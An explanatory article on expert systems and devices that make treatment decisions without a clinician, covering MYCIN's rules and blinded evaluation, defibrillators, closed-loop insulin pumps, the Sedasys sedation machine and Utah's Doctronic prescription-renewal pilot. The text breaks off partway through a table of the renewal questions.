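# Expert systems that decide on medical treatment without a clinician

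## What it means for a machine to decide on treatment alone

An expert system is a computer program that applies specialist knowledge to reach a decision. Most medical expert systems have advised doctors, but a smaller group treats patients directly. Implanted defibrillators and insulin pumps have done so for years, and in 2026 Utah began pilots in which software renews prescriptions and, in one of them, also writes initial prescriptions. These systems make autonomous decisions, meaning treatment decisions that take effect without a clinician approving the specific case.

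When the term "expert system" came into general use around 1975, it mostly meant a program made of written if-then rules. The Stanford team behind MYCIN, a program for choosing antibiotics, set three requirements in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*: expert-level answers to complex problems, reasoning that people can understand, and room to add new knowledge easily. A modern model trained on data can meet the first requirement even if its makers cannot trace how it reached a given answer. *A Multimedia Interactive Education System for Prostate Cancer Patients* defines an expert system only by performance at or near the level of a human expert in some field. The broader definition is more useful here because a wrong dose does the same damage whether a written rule, a control formula or a trained model produced it.

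### Advice, diagnosis and intervention

A program that decides on an intervention changes what happens to the patient, for example by starting a drug, changing a dose or delivering an electric shock. Declining to renew a prescription also counts, because the patient then goes without the medicine. A program that gives advice makes a suggestion to a clinician, who may ignore it. A program that makes a diagnosis names the patient's condition, which often points to a treatment but does not start one.

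An intervention decision differs from advice or a diagnosis in that the treatment goes ahead even if no human does anything after the program produces its output.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains the codes US doctors use to report their services, classifies these systems a little differently. The AMA's *Appendix S Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* groups expert systems with machine learning and labels them assistive, augmentative or autonomous. It divides "autonomous" into three levels. Level I software draws conclusions and offers options, but a physician or other qualified professional must act before any option is carried out. Level II software starts the process and gives the physician an alert or a chance to override. Level III software starts treatment, and the physician has to take the initiative to contest it. The AMA's "autonomous"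 category therefore includes Level I programs that, by the do-nothing test, only advise or diagnose.

A revised version of the AMA's *CPT Appendix S* keeps the three levels and says more about the doctor's role. Discoveries in Health Policy's *Appendix S from A to Z* (2026) reports finding it online in June 2026 as the edition for 2027. Level II software must allow a reasonable opportunity to stop an action before it happens. Software at Level III, the highest, carries on unless someone intervenes, but a physician still reviews its performance, typically over several interventions, to see whether the treatment is meeting its goals.

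### Degrees of oversight

How closely a clinician watches is a separate matter from what the program does. Five degrees cover most arrangements.

| Oversight | When a clinician looks | Everyday counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Prior review | Before each decision takes effect | A senior doctor countersigns a student's prescription before the pharmacy fills it |
| Live monitoring with a veto | As decisions take effect, with the power to stop them | A driving instructor sits beside the learner with a second brake pedal |
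| Full retrospective review | Afterwards, at every decision | A shop owner goes through all of the day's receipts each evening |
| Sampled retrospective review | Afterwards, at some of the decisions | A tax office audits a small share of returns |
| None | At no individual decision | A thermostat switches the heating on |

Under prior review, the machine does not decide alone, however good its suggestions are, because no treatment reaches the patient until somebody agrees to it. In the other four rows of the table, treatment goes ahead if nobody intervenes.

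A veto is useful only if the doctor has time to use it. A doctor can stop a drug order that sits at the pharmacy for an hour, but can hardly stop a shock that follows within seconds of a dangerous heart rhythm. Retrospective review cannot undo a dose, but it can still protect the same patient if the treatment runs for months and the reviewer finds the mistake in the first week. If the harm is immediate, only later patients benefit. Even when clinician oversight is "none", people wrote the rules or picked the training data, and drew up the formulary, the fixed list of medicines the system may handle.

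### What the clinician was doing

A hospital doctor treating a patient with a fever, a stiff neck and a bad headache has at least five jobs: gathering the facts, judging them, noticing the unexpected, keeping the record and answering for the result. When people talk about a decision, they usually mean only judging the facts.

The facts come from the patient's history, an examination and a sample of spinal fluid sent to the laboratory. For infections, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* divides the doctor's judgment into four steps. The doctor first decides whether the infection is significant, because healthy people also carry bacteria and samples can be contaminated. The doctor then works out which organism or organisms might be responsible, and lists drugs likely to work against them. Last, the doctor picks the best drug for this patient, allowing for allergies, age, kidney function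 and whether the drug can get from the blood into the brain. A definite laboratory identification usually takes 24 to 48 hours or more. A very ill patient can't wait that long, so the doctor often has to choose a drug on partial evidence.

While treating a patient, the doctor also notices things nobody asked about, such as a rash under a sleeve or a test result that cannot be this patient's. No form lists this task, which makes it hard to specify for a program. The doctor records the examination findings and the treatment given so that the night shift can continue care, and answers for the outcome to the patient, the hospital and, if necessary, a court.

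A machine that decides on treatment alone takes over the clinician's judgement, but someone must still arrange for the clinician's other responsibilities to be met. Patients can enter their own symptoms and software can write the record, but a program cannot be held accountable by losing a licence or paying damages.

### MYCIN

MYCIN was an attempt to improve judgments about treatment, which were often poor. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes a 1972 study by Roberts and Visconti of 1,035 consecutive patients at a community hospital, 340 of whom received antimicrobial drugs. A panel of physicians and pharmacists rated 13% of those treatment decisions as rational and 66% as clearly irrational. Among patients who needed the drugs but whose treatment the panel judged irrational, 62.5% had received a drug that was wrong for their condition.

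Work on MYCIN began at Stanford in 1972. The group included Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, the pharmacologist Stanley Cohen, the infectious disease physician Stanton Axline and the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan. They first planned a program that would monitor doctors' prescriptions and warn of poor ones, but it would have needed data from three separate Stanford computers. A program that had the doctor type in the facts was quicker to build, so MYCIN became a consultation program in which a physician answered questions at a terminal and then received a recommendation. This design later caused problems for its builders.

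The program stored its knowledge as rules, 200 at first and almost 500 by 1978. Shortliffe (1976), in *Details of the Consultation System*, prints several translated into English. RULE037 applies when an organism has not yet been identified with certainty, is gram-negative (a result of the standard laboratory dye test), is rod-shaped, and is aerobic, meaning that it grows in the presence of oxygen. The program then concludes with a strength of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

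MYCIN ran such rules backwards. It started from a goal, such as identifying the organism, found the rules whose conclusions bore on that goal, and checked their conditions one by one. If a condition was itself the conclusion of another rule, the program checked that rule's conditions too. It prompted the user for any information that only the laboratory or the doctor could supply.

Other rules dealt with drugs. RULE060 lists five drugs for the organism bacteroides, with clindamycin and chloramphenicol tied for first at 0.99 and erythromycin third at 0.57. RULE145 excludes clindamycin, erythromycin and three other drugs if the patient has meningitis. Together, the two rules leave chloramphenicol at the top of the list for a patient with bacteroides meningitis.

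The 0.8 in RULE037 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true) that an expert attached to the rule. Doctors could also attach a certainty to their answers. MYCIN took the lowest certainty among a rule's conditions and multiplied it by the rule's certainty factor. If the doctor was sure of everything except the oxygen test, which they rated 0.7, RULE037 contributed a certainty of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

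Often more than one rule pointed to the same conclusion. For two positive factors the program combined them like this:

CF = CF1 + CF2 × (1 − CF1)

Suppose RULE037 applies in full and gives 0.8, and a second rule, based on the patient's history, gives 0.4 for the same family of bacteria. The first rule falls 0.2 short of certainty, and the second closes four tenths of that gap, so the total is 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.88. Taking the rules in the other order gives the same total, 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.88. The total rises towards 1 as rules are added but never exceeds it, and it reaches 1 only if one of the rules is itself certain.

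The formula counts each rule as independent evidence, so ten rules at a modest 0.3 each add up to about 0.97, even if several rest on much the same observation. It also handled contrary evidence badly. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes a case in which eight or nine supporting rules had brought a hypothesis to 0.999 and a single contrary rule of strength 0.8 then reduced it to 0.199. Because MYCIN disregarded anything that did not exceed 0.2, that one rule was enough to eliminate the hypothesis. The team changed the arithmetic for mixed evidence around 1977, after which the same case came out at 0.99. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that the original definition of the factors also contradicts the functions for combining them.

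In 1979, William Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much MYCIN's results depended on the exact certainty factors in its rules. They rounded the factors to coarser and coarser scales and reran ten meningitis cases. When only 0, 0.5 and 1 remained on the positive side of the scale, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the recommended therapy changed in only three. One antibiotic kills many kinds of bacteria, so a somewhat wrong diagnosis often leads to the same prescription. This would not hold in a field where each diagnosis needs its own treatment.

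### The blinded evaluation

The best-known test of the program had used the same ten cases. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, first published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) examined how experts would judge MYCIN's prescriptions without knowing their source. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records, including tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. The researchers summarized each case up to the point just before treatment. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford prescribed from these summaries: five faculty specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. The treatments the county hospital had actually given formed a tenth set of prescriptions.

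Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, in random order and a uniform format. Nobody told them that one of the prescribers was a computer. For each case, they first wrote their own choice, then marked each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The first two marks counted as acceptable.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, of 80 | Cases acceptable to a majority, of 10 | Cases where therapy missed a treatable pathogen |
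|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, with 65% against a faculty average of 55.5%. It also covered every treatable infection while using few drugs. To be safe, the county hospital's doctors gave two or three antimicrobials in eight of the ten cases, but in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

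MYCIN's lead over the best faculty member was two ratings out of 80. Yu and colleagues report a significant difference among the ten prescribers taken together, but that group includes a student who scored 30%, and the test does not show that MYCIN was better than the top specialists. A fair reading is that MYCIN was as good as the Stanford faculty on ten hard cases.

Specialists who wrote the clinical literature on meningitis rejected more than four in ten of other specialists' prescriptions. In one of MYCIN's three failures, it chose penicillin alone for meningococcal meningitis. Four evaluators had made the same choice, but the other four wanted a second drug and marked it down. In hard cases, the highest achievable agreement rate, the share of a system's decisions that a reviewing clinician would also have made, is therefore well below 100%, and a system can score below that maximum without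 being wrong. Yu and colleagues thought the evaluators would have agreed more if the cases had been more routine.

The study tested only MYCIN's judgment. People had already collected, sorted and written up the facts, and no patient received a drug based on MYCIN's recommendations.

### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

The team planned to try the program on hospital wards but never did, and it stopped developing the medical knowledge in 1978. A later account, *Artificial Intelligence Based Approaches to Identify Molecular Determinants of Exceptional Health*, attributes this to legal concerns and the 30 minutes it took to enter the data. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, the builders' own account, supports the explanation about data entry but does not mention legal concerns. A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type in answers, many of them laboratory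 results already stored on other Stanford computers. On a busy machine, a consultation could last half an hour or an hour. Most physicians were also content with how they chose antibiotics. Two of the medical experts were leaving Stanford, money for extending the knowledge base was hard to find, and the researchers had become more interested in the next system. Within five years, new antibiotics had made the rules badly out of date.

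*Major Lessons from This Work*, by MYCIN's builders, cites liability to explain why physicians wanted to see the program's reasoning. A doctor would have to take responsibility for acting on the advice, and could be negligent if they did so without understanding the alternatives. This is a reason to build explanations into the program, but it is weak evidence that the law kept MYCIN out of hospitals.

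MYCIN also had gaps that the evaluation could not have exposed. McCarthy (1996), a computer scientist, entered the case of a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, and the program recommended only two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the course ended, because the diarrhoea cholera causes needs urgent treatment. McCarthy also entered a culture of amniotic fluid from a male patient, and MYCIN accepted it. Neither lapse does much harm when a physician reads the advice, since any physician knows to treat the diarrhoea as well. If the advice went straight to a pharmacy, the cholera patient would get only the tetracycline.

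Stanford's next program, ONCOCIN, went into limited use in the university's cancer clinic in May 1981. It recommended chemotherapy for patients on experimental treatment plans. Its designers had studied the clinic's routine before designing it. A session took five to seven minutes and replaced a paper form that doctors already filled in. The doctor examined the patient, entered the findings, and accepted or changed the recommendation. A printer beside the terminal then produced the progress note for the doctor to check, sign and put in the chart.

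## Devices that already treat patients automatically

Defibrillators and insulin pumps, unlike ONCOCIN, treat patients without a doctor's approval, and they use far less medical knowledge than Stanford's programs did. An insulin pump uses a formula, a stream of glucose readings and a few numbers about the patient.

### The closed loop

A closed-loop device repeatedly measures a patient's body and adjusts the treatment automatically. In *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides such a device into three parts. A sensor takes a reading, a control algorithm compares it with a target and calculates an adjustment, and an actuator, such as a pump, delivers the adjustment. The sensor's next reading then reflects the patient's response.

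The main advantage of a closed-loop device is that it can correct its own errors. If a dose is too small, the device detects this from the next reading and gives more, so the algorithm doesn't require an exact estimate of how strongly a patient will respond to a drug.

Closed-loop control works badly when the body responds slowly. The device can give more of a drug before the earlier dose has taken effect, and so swing between too much and too little. Closed loops therefore suit problems where the body responds within seconds or a few hours and a sensor can follow the response. The sensor's reading must also be a good proxy for what the doctor wants to control. The FDA gives the example of newborn babies on oxygen. Continuous blood tests may be impossible, so the device relies on a light sensor on the skin, and its maker has to establish how far the sensor's readings differ from those of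 blood tests.

A closed-loop device that works well can also hide a patient's decline. Suppose a patient is bleeding internally and the device keeps raising the dose of a drug that supports blood pressure. The pressure stays normal, so the monitor's alarm never sounds. The FDA warns of this masking and recommends that devices show how much treatment they have been giving, since a rising dose may be the only sign that the patient is getting worse.

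### Defibrillators

In ventricular fibrillation, the lower chambers of the heart quiver and pump no blood. An electric shock can stop the quivering and let a normal rhythm return. Ventricular tachycardia, an abnormally fast rhythm that starts in the same chambers, sometimes needs a shock too.

To use a public defibrillator, a bystander sticks two pads on the chest of someone who has collapsed. The device records the heart's electrical signal for several seconds and uses features such as its rate and shape to classify the rhythm as shockable or not. If it is shockable, some models deliver the shock automatically. Others prompt the bystander to press a button, but the device has still made the decision, because the bystander cannot check the rhythm.

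In 1997, the American Heart Association published targets for the sensitivity and specificity of automated external defibrillators. Sensitivity is the share of shockable rhythms for which the device advises a shock, and specificity is the share of other rhythms for which it does not. Philips lists the targets in a user manual, and *Philips HeartStart FR3 Defibrillator*, Innolitics' copy of an FDA document, gives the test results for that model.

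| Rhythm | Correct decision | Required accuracy | Philips FR3 in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | Shock | Over 90% | 98.7% (coarse fibrillation) |
| Ventricular tachycardia | Shock | Over 75% | 78% |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | Over 99% | 100% |
| No electrical activity | No shock | Over 95% | 100% |
| Other non-shockable rhythms | No shock | Over 95% | 100% |

The targets are stricter for unnecessary shocks than for missed ones. A shock can cause fibrillation in a heart that is beating normally, whereas a device that misses fibrillation will analyse the rhythm again a few minutes later. The repeat analysis only partly makes up for the miss, because the odds of survival fall with every minute of delay.

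Even these targets would allow many mistakes. In 2,616 recordings from real use of the FR3's algorithm, experts classed 324 rhythms as shockable and 2,205 as non-shockable, and could not classify the rest. The algorithm was right about 312 of the shockable rhythms and 2,202 of the non-shockable ones, so only 3 of its 315 shock decisions were wrong. On the same recordings, a device with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would have made about 292 correct shock decisions and 110 wrong ones, because when most cases need no treatment, even a small error rate among them produces a large share of the treatments.

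Deciding when to treat is harder for an implanted defibrillator, because it monitors people who are awake and whose hearts also speed up when they do things like climb stairs. A doctor programs the heart rate at which the device should react and how long the fast rhythm must last. Above that rate, the device runs further checks, called discriminators, to determine whether the rhythm comes from the lower chambers. It can then try a burst of small pacing impulses, which often ends the episode painlessly. If that fails, it gives a shock and checks the rhythm again.

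The discriminators can be wrong. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* describes a patient whose device reacted to beats 370 milliseconds apart, or about 162 a minute, because the patient had once had ventricular tachycardia at that rate. The patient then developed atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the upper chambers that should not have led to a shock. One discriminator compared the timing of the chambers and classified them as beating independently, which suggests ventricular tachycardia. Another compared the shape of eight beats with a reference beat. The average match was below 70%, which also suggested ventricular tachycardia, and the device shocked the patient.

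Rhythms from the heart's upper chambers caused more than 80% of the inappropriate shocks from implanted defibrillators in the MADIT II trial, according to *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction*. Patients who received such shocks had twice the risk of death. This doesn't prove that the shocks caused any deaths, because a failing heart is more likely both to develop these rhythms and to stop.

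The MADIT-RIT trial, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012, gave better evidence because it assigned the settings at random. Its 1,500 patients had never had a dangerous heart rhythm but were at high risk of one. Each received a defibrillator set to one of three programs, which differed in how long the device waited before treating.

| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
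| Wait at 170–199 beats a minute | 2.5 seconds | No treatment | 60 seconds |
| Wait at 200–249 | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Wait at 250 or more | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Hazard of a first inappropriate treatment | 1 (reference) | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Hazard of death (95% confidence interval) | 1 (reference) | 0.45 (0.24–0.85) | 0.56 (0.30–1.02) |

Over an average of 1.4 years, the high-rate and delayed programs both led to over three quarters less inappropriate pacing and shocks than the usual settings. Deaths fell by about half with the high-rate program. They fell by a similar amount with the delayed program, but that result could just about be chance. The confidence intervals are wide because few patients died during the trial. Boston Scientific, which makes defibrillators, paid for the trial, though it had no obvious interest in showing that the usual settings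 were harmful.

Many episodes of ventricular tachycardia stop by themselves, but the old settings treated them before they could. Doctors had assumed that shocking quickly was safe. In *AHA*, Stuart's news report on the trial, the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff urged doctors to adopt the principle of "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy". He accepted that devices would then miss some important rhythms.

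All three groups had the same hardware, and the difference in results came from a few settings that a doctor entered. Those settings can also become outdated while the device is in a patient. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* notes that far more people live with devices that doctors programmed before the trials than receive new ones in any year. Someone has to call these patients in to change the settings.

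### Insulin pumps

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin leads over hours to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Too much can cause confusion, seizures or death, sometimes within an hour. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes and a controller adjusts how much insulin a pump delivers.

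Control-IQ, the controller in Tandem Diabetes insulin pumps, predicts the patient's glucose 30 minutes ahead. It raises the background flow of insulin if the prediction is high, reduces it if the prediction is somewhat low, and stops it if the prediction is below 70 mg/dL. If the prediction is above 180 mg/dL, it can also add a correction dose, at most once an hour. The patient still has to enter meals into the pump, because food raises glucose faster than insulin delivered under the skin can lower it.

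A correction dose depends on the target, on how far one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose, and on how much insulin from earlier doses is still active. Take a patient at 250 mg/dL with a target of 110, whose glucose falls by 40 for each unit:

(250 − 110) ÷ 40 = 3.5 units

If 1.5 units of insulin from an earlier dose are still working, the controller subtracts them from the 3.5 units it calculated and gives 2.0. The active insulin should lower glucose from 250 to 190 mg/dL, and the new dose should lower it to 110. Without the subtraction, the patient would have 5 units at work, and glucose would be heading for 50 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. Because the sensor reports every five minutes, a controller that ignored active insulin could repeat the mistake many times before the first dose had taken full effect.

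The pump tracks active insulin, which has been given but has not yet taken full effect, to account for the delay between a dose and the body's response. The FDA recommends that makers consider limits on the total drug given, including any the body has not yet responded to, on the highest and lowest dose, and on how quickly the dose may change. Control-IQ adds a safety margin by giving only 60% of the correction it calculates, which would be 1.2 units if the predicted value were the example's 250.

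If the sensor fails, the control loop has no measurements to act on, so the device needs a fallback mode, a simpler way of operating that it enters when it detects a fault. In the FDA's example, a device with a disconnected sensor alerts the user and keeps delivering the drug at a preset rate, as pumps did before automation.

Randomized trials have found moderate benefits. In a 2019 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Brown and colleagues followed 168 people with type 1 diabetes for six months. Those using Control-IQ increased the time their glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL from 61% to 71%, a gain of about two and a half hours a day, while those using an ordinary pump and a sensor stayed at 59%. These figures came from the same kind of sensor that steers the pump, but a laboratory test of average glucose also improved.

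In 2022 the Bionic Pancreas Research Group tested a device that needs only the patient's weight to start and then learns the doses itself. Patients don't count carbohydrates; they only report whether a meal is the usual size, larger or smaller. Among 219 people over 13 weeks, glycated haemoglobin, a laboratory measure of average glucose, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the device and stayed at 7.7% with usual care. There were 17.7 episodes of severe low glucose per 100 patient-years with the device and 10.8 with usual care, a difference that could easily be chance in a trial of that size.

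Newer work extends automation to type 2 diabetes, which is much more common than type 1. The FDA cleared an updated Control-IQ for adults with type 2 in February 2025. Kudva and colleagues reported a trial in 319 such patients in the same journal that year. Time in the target range rose from 48% to 64% with the automated pump and from 51% to 52% in the comparison group.

The three trials had about 700 participants in total, too few to reveal rare faults. Wider use revealed faults that led to two recalls in 2026. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports that some Tandem Mobi pumps detected blockages that did not exist. The pump then suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted it. By October 28, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths, and the FDA put the recall in its most serious class. The number of injuries is not small, but we can't calculate a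 rate without knowing how many people used the pump.

Insulet, which makes the Omnipod, announced in May 2026 that some pods might have a small tear in the tube that carries insulin under the skin. The affected lots held about 7 million pods, and the company knew of 24 serious events and no deaths. It was already correcting other Omnipod 5 pods under a notice from March. Insulet estimated that the May correction would cost up to $50 million (Fierce Biotech, *Insulet issues voluntary correction for Omnipod devices in leaky insulin fault*). The lots included pods for the automated Omnipod 5 and for models that patients control by hand, so the fault didn't depend on how the dose was chosen. Automation doesn't fix the leak either, because the controller responds to rising glucose by delivering more insulin, some of which also leaks out.

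The dose calculation was not at fault in either recall. The Mobi pump stopped when something seemed wrong, as a cautious designer would want. Stopping protects a patient from too much insulin, but it is dangerous for someone who sleeps through the alarm and gets no insulin until morning.

### Sedasys

Propofol is a sedative that works and wears off quickly, but a little too much can stop a patient's breathing. Under its US label, only people trained in general anaesthesia should give it. Sedasys, a machine from Johnson & Johnson's Ethicon business, allowed a gastroenterologist and a nurse to give it during a colonoscopy or an upper endoscopy, an examination of the gullet and stomach with a flexible camera.

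The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes how the machine worked. The clinician entered a dose rate, with a cap on the starting level. The machine calculated an opening dose from the patient's weight, gave it over three minutes, then continued at the chosen rate. Throughout, it tracked oxygen, breathing, pulse and blood pressure, and regularly prompted the patient to squeeze a handset. At the first signs of trouble, such as blood oxygen falling to 92%, it paused the drug and later resumed at a lower rate. If breathing stopped or oxygen became too low, it stopped the drug, and only the clinician could restart it.

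Sedasys could reduce the drug dose by itself, but any increase needed a person. Low blood pressure set off an alarm but no automatic change, because the cause might be a reflex unrelated to the drug.

In the main trial, 1,000 patients at eight sites were sedated either by Sedasys or by a nurse using the usual combination of a benzodiazepine and an opioid. During colonoscopy, a combined measure of how far and how long blood oxygen fell was 17.8 with Sedasys and 98.8 without it. The difference in upper endoscopy was smaller and could have been due to chance. Colonoscopy patients also recovered faster with Sedasys, taking 2.7 minutes on average compared with 6.3. But 12 of the 496 Sedasys patients became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with 5 of the 504 others.

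The machine may not have caused all of that deep sedation, because clinicians could press a button for an extra dose and did so in 77% of the colonoscopies with Sedasys. The trial also had no group in which an anaesthetist gave propofol, so although the machine compared well with a nurse using older drugs, the trial could not show that it could replace an anaesthetist.

An advisory panel backed approval of Sedasys by 8 votes to 2 in 2009, with conditions, but the FDA refused. It held that the episodes of deep sedation weighed against letting staff without anaesthesia training give propofol, and that no clinical study had tested the maker's proposed training. The FDA approved the machine in May 2013, after an independent body had developed a training programme and the maker had agreed that an anaesthesia provider must be immediately available. This was needed because Sedasys could stop the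 drug but could not open a blocked airway or breathe for the patient.

The American Society of Anesthesiologists supported the FDA's original refusal. *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*, in Becker's Hospital Review, lists among its objections thin safety data and the machine's inability to prevent or manage loss of consciousness. According to MIT Technology Review, the society called replacing human expertise dangerous, then dropped its opposition once the company agreed to limit the machine to certain procedures. Anaesthetists had income at stake, but the trial supports their point about loss of consciousness.

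The maker, Johnson & Johnson, gave a more favorable account in *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System For Healthy Patients* (2013), claiming that the system reduced the risks of oversedation. The claim is based on the good oxygen results and omits the comparison of 12 patients against 5.

Ethicon withdrew its Sedasys sedation machine in March 2016 after poor sales. Gapinski (2016), writing for a surgical trade magazine, quotes the company as saying it wanted to invest in faster-growing businesses. The company denied that safety had played a part. PlainRecalls' *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2015) lists a recall in the FDA's most serious class that began in May 2015, but the hospitals that spoke to Gapinski were sorry to lose the machine. One in Seattle had used it in more than 8,000 procedures and said the decision was purely economic.

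A case with Sedasys cost $150 to $200, compared with $600 to $2,000 for an anaesthesia professional. However, the professional billed separately, while the hospital had to pay for the machine's supplies out of its fixed fee for the procedure, so insurers stood to save money at hospitals' expense. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study*, a US government summary, also attributes the machine's failure to anaesthetists' opposition and the rule that only a clinician could raise the dose. Jeffrey Apfelbaum, who had chaired the anaesthetists' review of the machine, told Gapinski that its withdrawal was a disappointment.

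### Whether prescribing meets the same conditions

All of these devices have a narrow task. A public defibrillator decides only whether to shock a person whom a bystander has already found unconscious. Renewing a prescription is a fairly similar task, since the drug and dose are already set and the program mainly has to check whether anything has changed. A first prescription starts with a complaint that could have dozens of causes, and the program may misidentify the problem before it chooses a drug. Even a renewal depends on facts that no sensor supplies, such as which other tablets the patient takes. A manufacturer can measure a glucose sensor's error, but nobody has a comparable figure for how well patients remember their other tablets.

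The devices also get much faster feedback than prescribing programs do. A defibrillator can tell within seconds whether a shock has worked. A blood pressure tablet takes weeks to show its full effect, a change in thyroid hormone dose needs a blood test after about six weeks, and a contraceptive pill provides no feedback unless it fails. A program that renews such drugs without a new measurement is not running a closed loop, so a wrong dose will be repeated at the next renewal. For some drugs, a simple remedy is to refuse renewal without a recent blood pressure reading or laboratory result. This creates a loop with feedback only every few months, and it also introduces the masking problem, since repeated dose increases might keep blood pressure steady while the kidney disease that is raising it gets worse.

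A safe fallback is even harder to provide for prescribing software. When Sedasys stopped the drug, the patient usually woke up, and an insulin pump can return to its preset rate. When prescribing software does not reach a decision, the patient may run out of medicine. That hardly matters for a hay fever tablet, but it can cause seizures in someone with epilepsy. The Mobi recall shows why stopping should not be assumed safe for every drug. For most renewals, the closest equivalent to a preset rate is a short supply at the old dose until a clinician has reviewed the case, unless continuing the drug is more dangerous than stopping it. A first prescription has no old dose, so the only fallback is a person who can see the patient soon.

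Finally, a clinician sets the limits for most of these devices, and MADIT-RIT shows how much the choice of limits matters. When software renews a prescription, it starts from a dose that a clinician once chose for that patient, although that dose may be out of date, like the settings in an old defibrillator. For a first prescription, the formulary and permitted doses are the same for everyone. Public defibrillators also use the same limits for everyone, but the criteria for giving a shock vary little from person to person, while the right drug and dose vary a great deal. Uniform limits on first prescriptions will therefore either exclude many patients whom the software could have treated or allow some wrong prescriptions.

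## How prescribing software reaches a decision

Doctronic, a New York company, runs the first software that Utah authorized to renew prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs the state's regulatory sandbox, a legal programme that suspends named rules for one company for a limited time so that it can test a product. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) includes the company's own account of each step in the process, as Schedule B. The company and the state signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

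### One renewal, from request to pharmacy

A hypothetical patient has taken 10 mg of lisinopril a day for three years to control high blood pressure and has a week of tablets left. On Doctronic's website, the patient opens a free account after acknowledging a notice that generative AI will handle the request.

An identity service such as CLEAR or ID.me then checks who the patient is. Patients must also verify that they are in Utah, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Linking each account to one verified person stops someone from collecting the same drug several times under different accounts. The check can turn away a genuine patient whose documents are out of date, and it cannot establish who will take the tablets.

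Next, the patient photographs the bottle or an old label. Image-recognition software reads the drug, dose and instructions, and compares the name on the label with the verified identity. Labels fade, people change their names, and the software might misread a worn "10 mg" as "40 mg". If it cannot read or match the label, it tells the patient it can't help and gives an email address for technical support. The patient may ask for a doctor at any point, but a failed photograph does not automatically trigger a referral to one. Drug Topics (2026) warns that requiring a photograph and internet access may exclude patients who use little technology. The process also does not help people who find out at the pharmacy counter that their refills have lapsed.

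The software then looks up the patient's latest prescription in Surescripts, a national database of filled prescriptions. This can catch a misread label or an old bottle. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the software escalates the case to a human clinician for a decision.

Surescripts holds much less information than a doctor's file. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a full health record may add, including laboratory results, blood pressure readings, diagnoses the patient might not mention, and notes from recent visits. Suppose a doctor told the lisinopril patient last month to stop the drug because their kidneys were getting worse. The old prescription can still look active in the pharmacy data, so the query would not flag a problem.

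The office accepts that a health record supports a better decision, but argues that much ordinary prescribing is done without one. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of refills with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states can extend a prescription on dispensing history alone if they can't reach the prescriber. But a pharmacist's emergency refill only supplies the patient until the prescriber can decide, whereas Doctronic's renewal replaces the prescriber's decision. The office also concedes that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats. It recommends that Doctronic urge patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, but still serve those who decline both, because it did not want to restrict access for the roughly 22% of Utah adults who have no primary care provider.

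After the database query, the software questions the patient. Schedule B divides the questions into eight parts. The table gives examples of how each part might apply to lisinopril and how an honest answer could still mislead.

| Part | Example for lisinopril | How the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Drug, dose, frequency and route | 10 mg by mouth, once a day | The patient reads out the label but skips doses |
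| Reason for the drug | High blood pressure | The patient doesn't know that it also treats their heart failure |
| Effectiveness | Recent readings at home | The cuff is the wrong size |
| Side effects | Dry cough, swollen lips | The patient blames the cough on a cold |
| Interactions | Potassium supplements, ibuprofen | The patient counts only prescribed drugs |
| Changes in health, and laboratory tests | Kidney function, potassium | The patient remembers the test but not the result |
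| Allergies | Any new reaction | The patient has forgotten a reaction years ago |
| Symptoms | Dizziness on standing | The patient puts it down to age |

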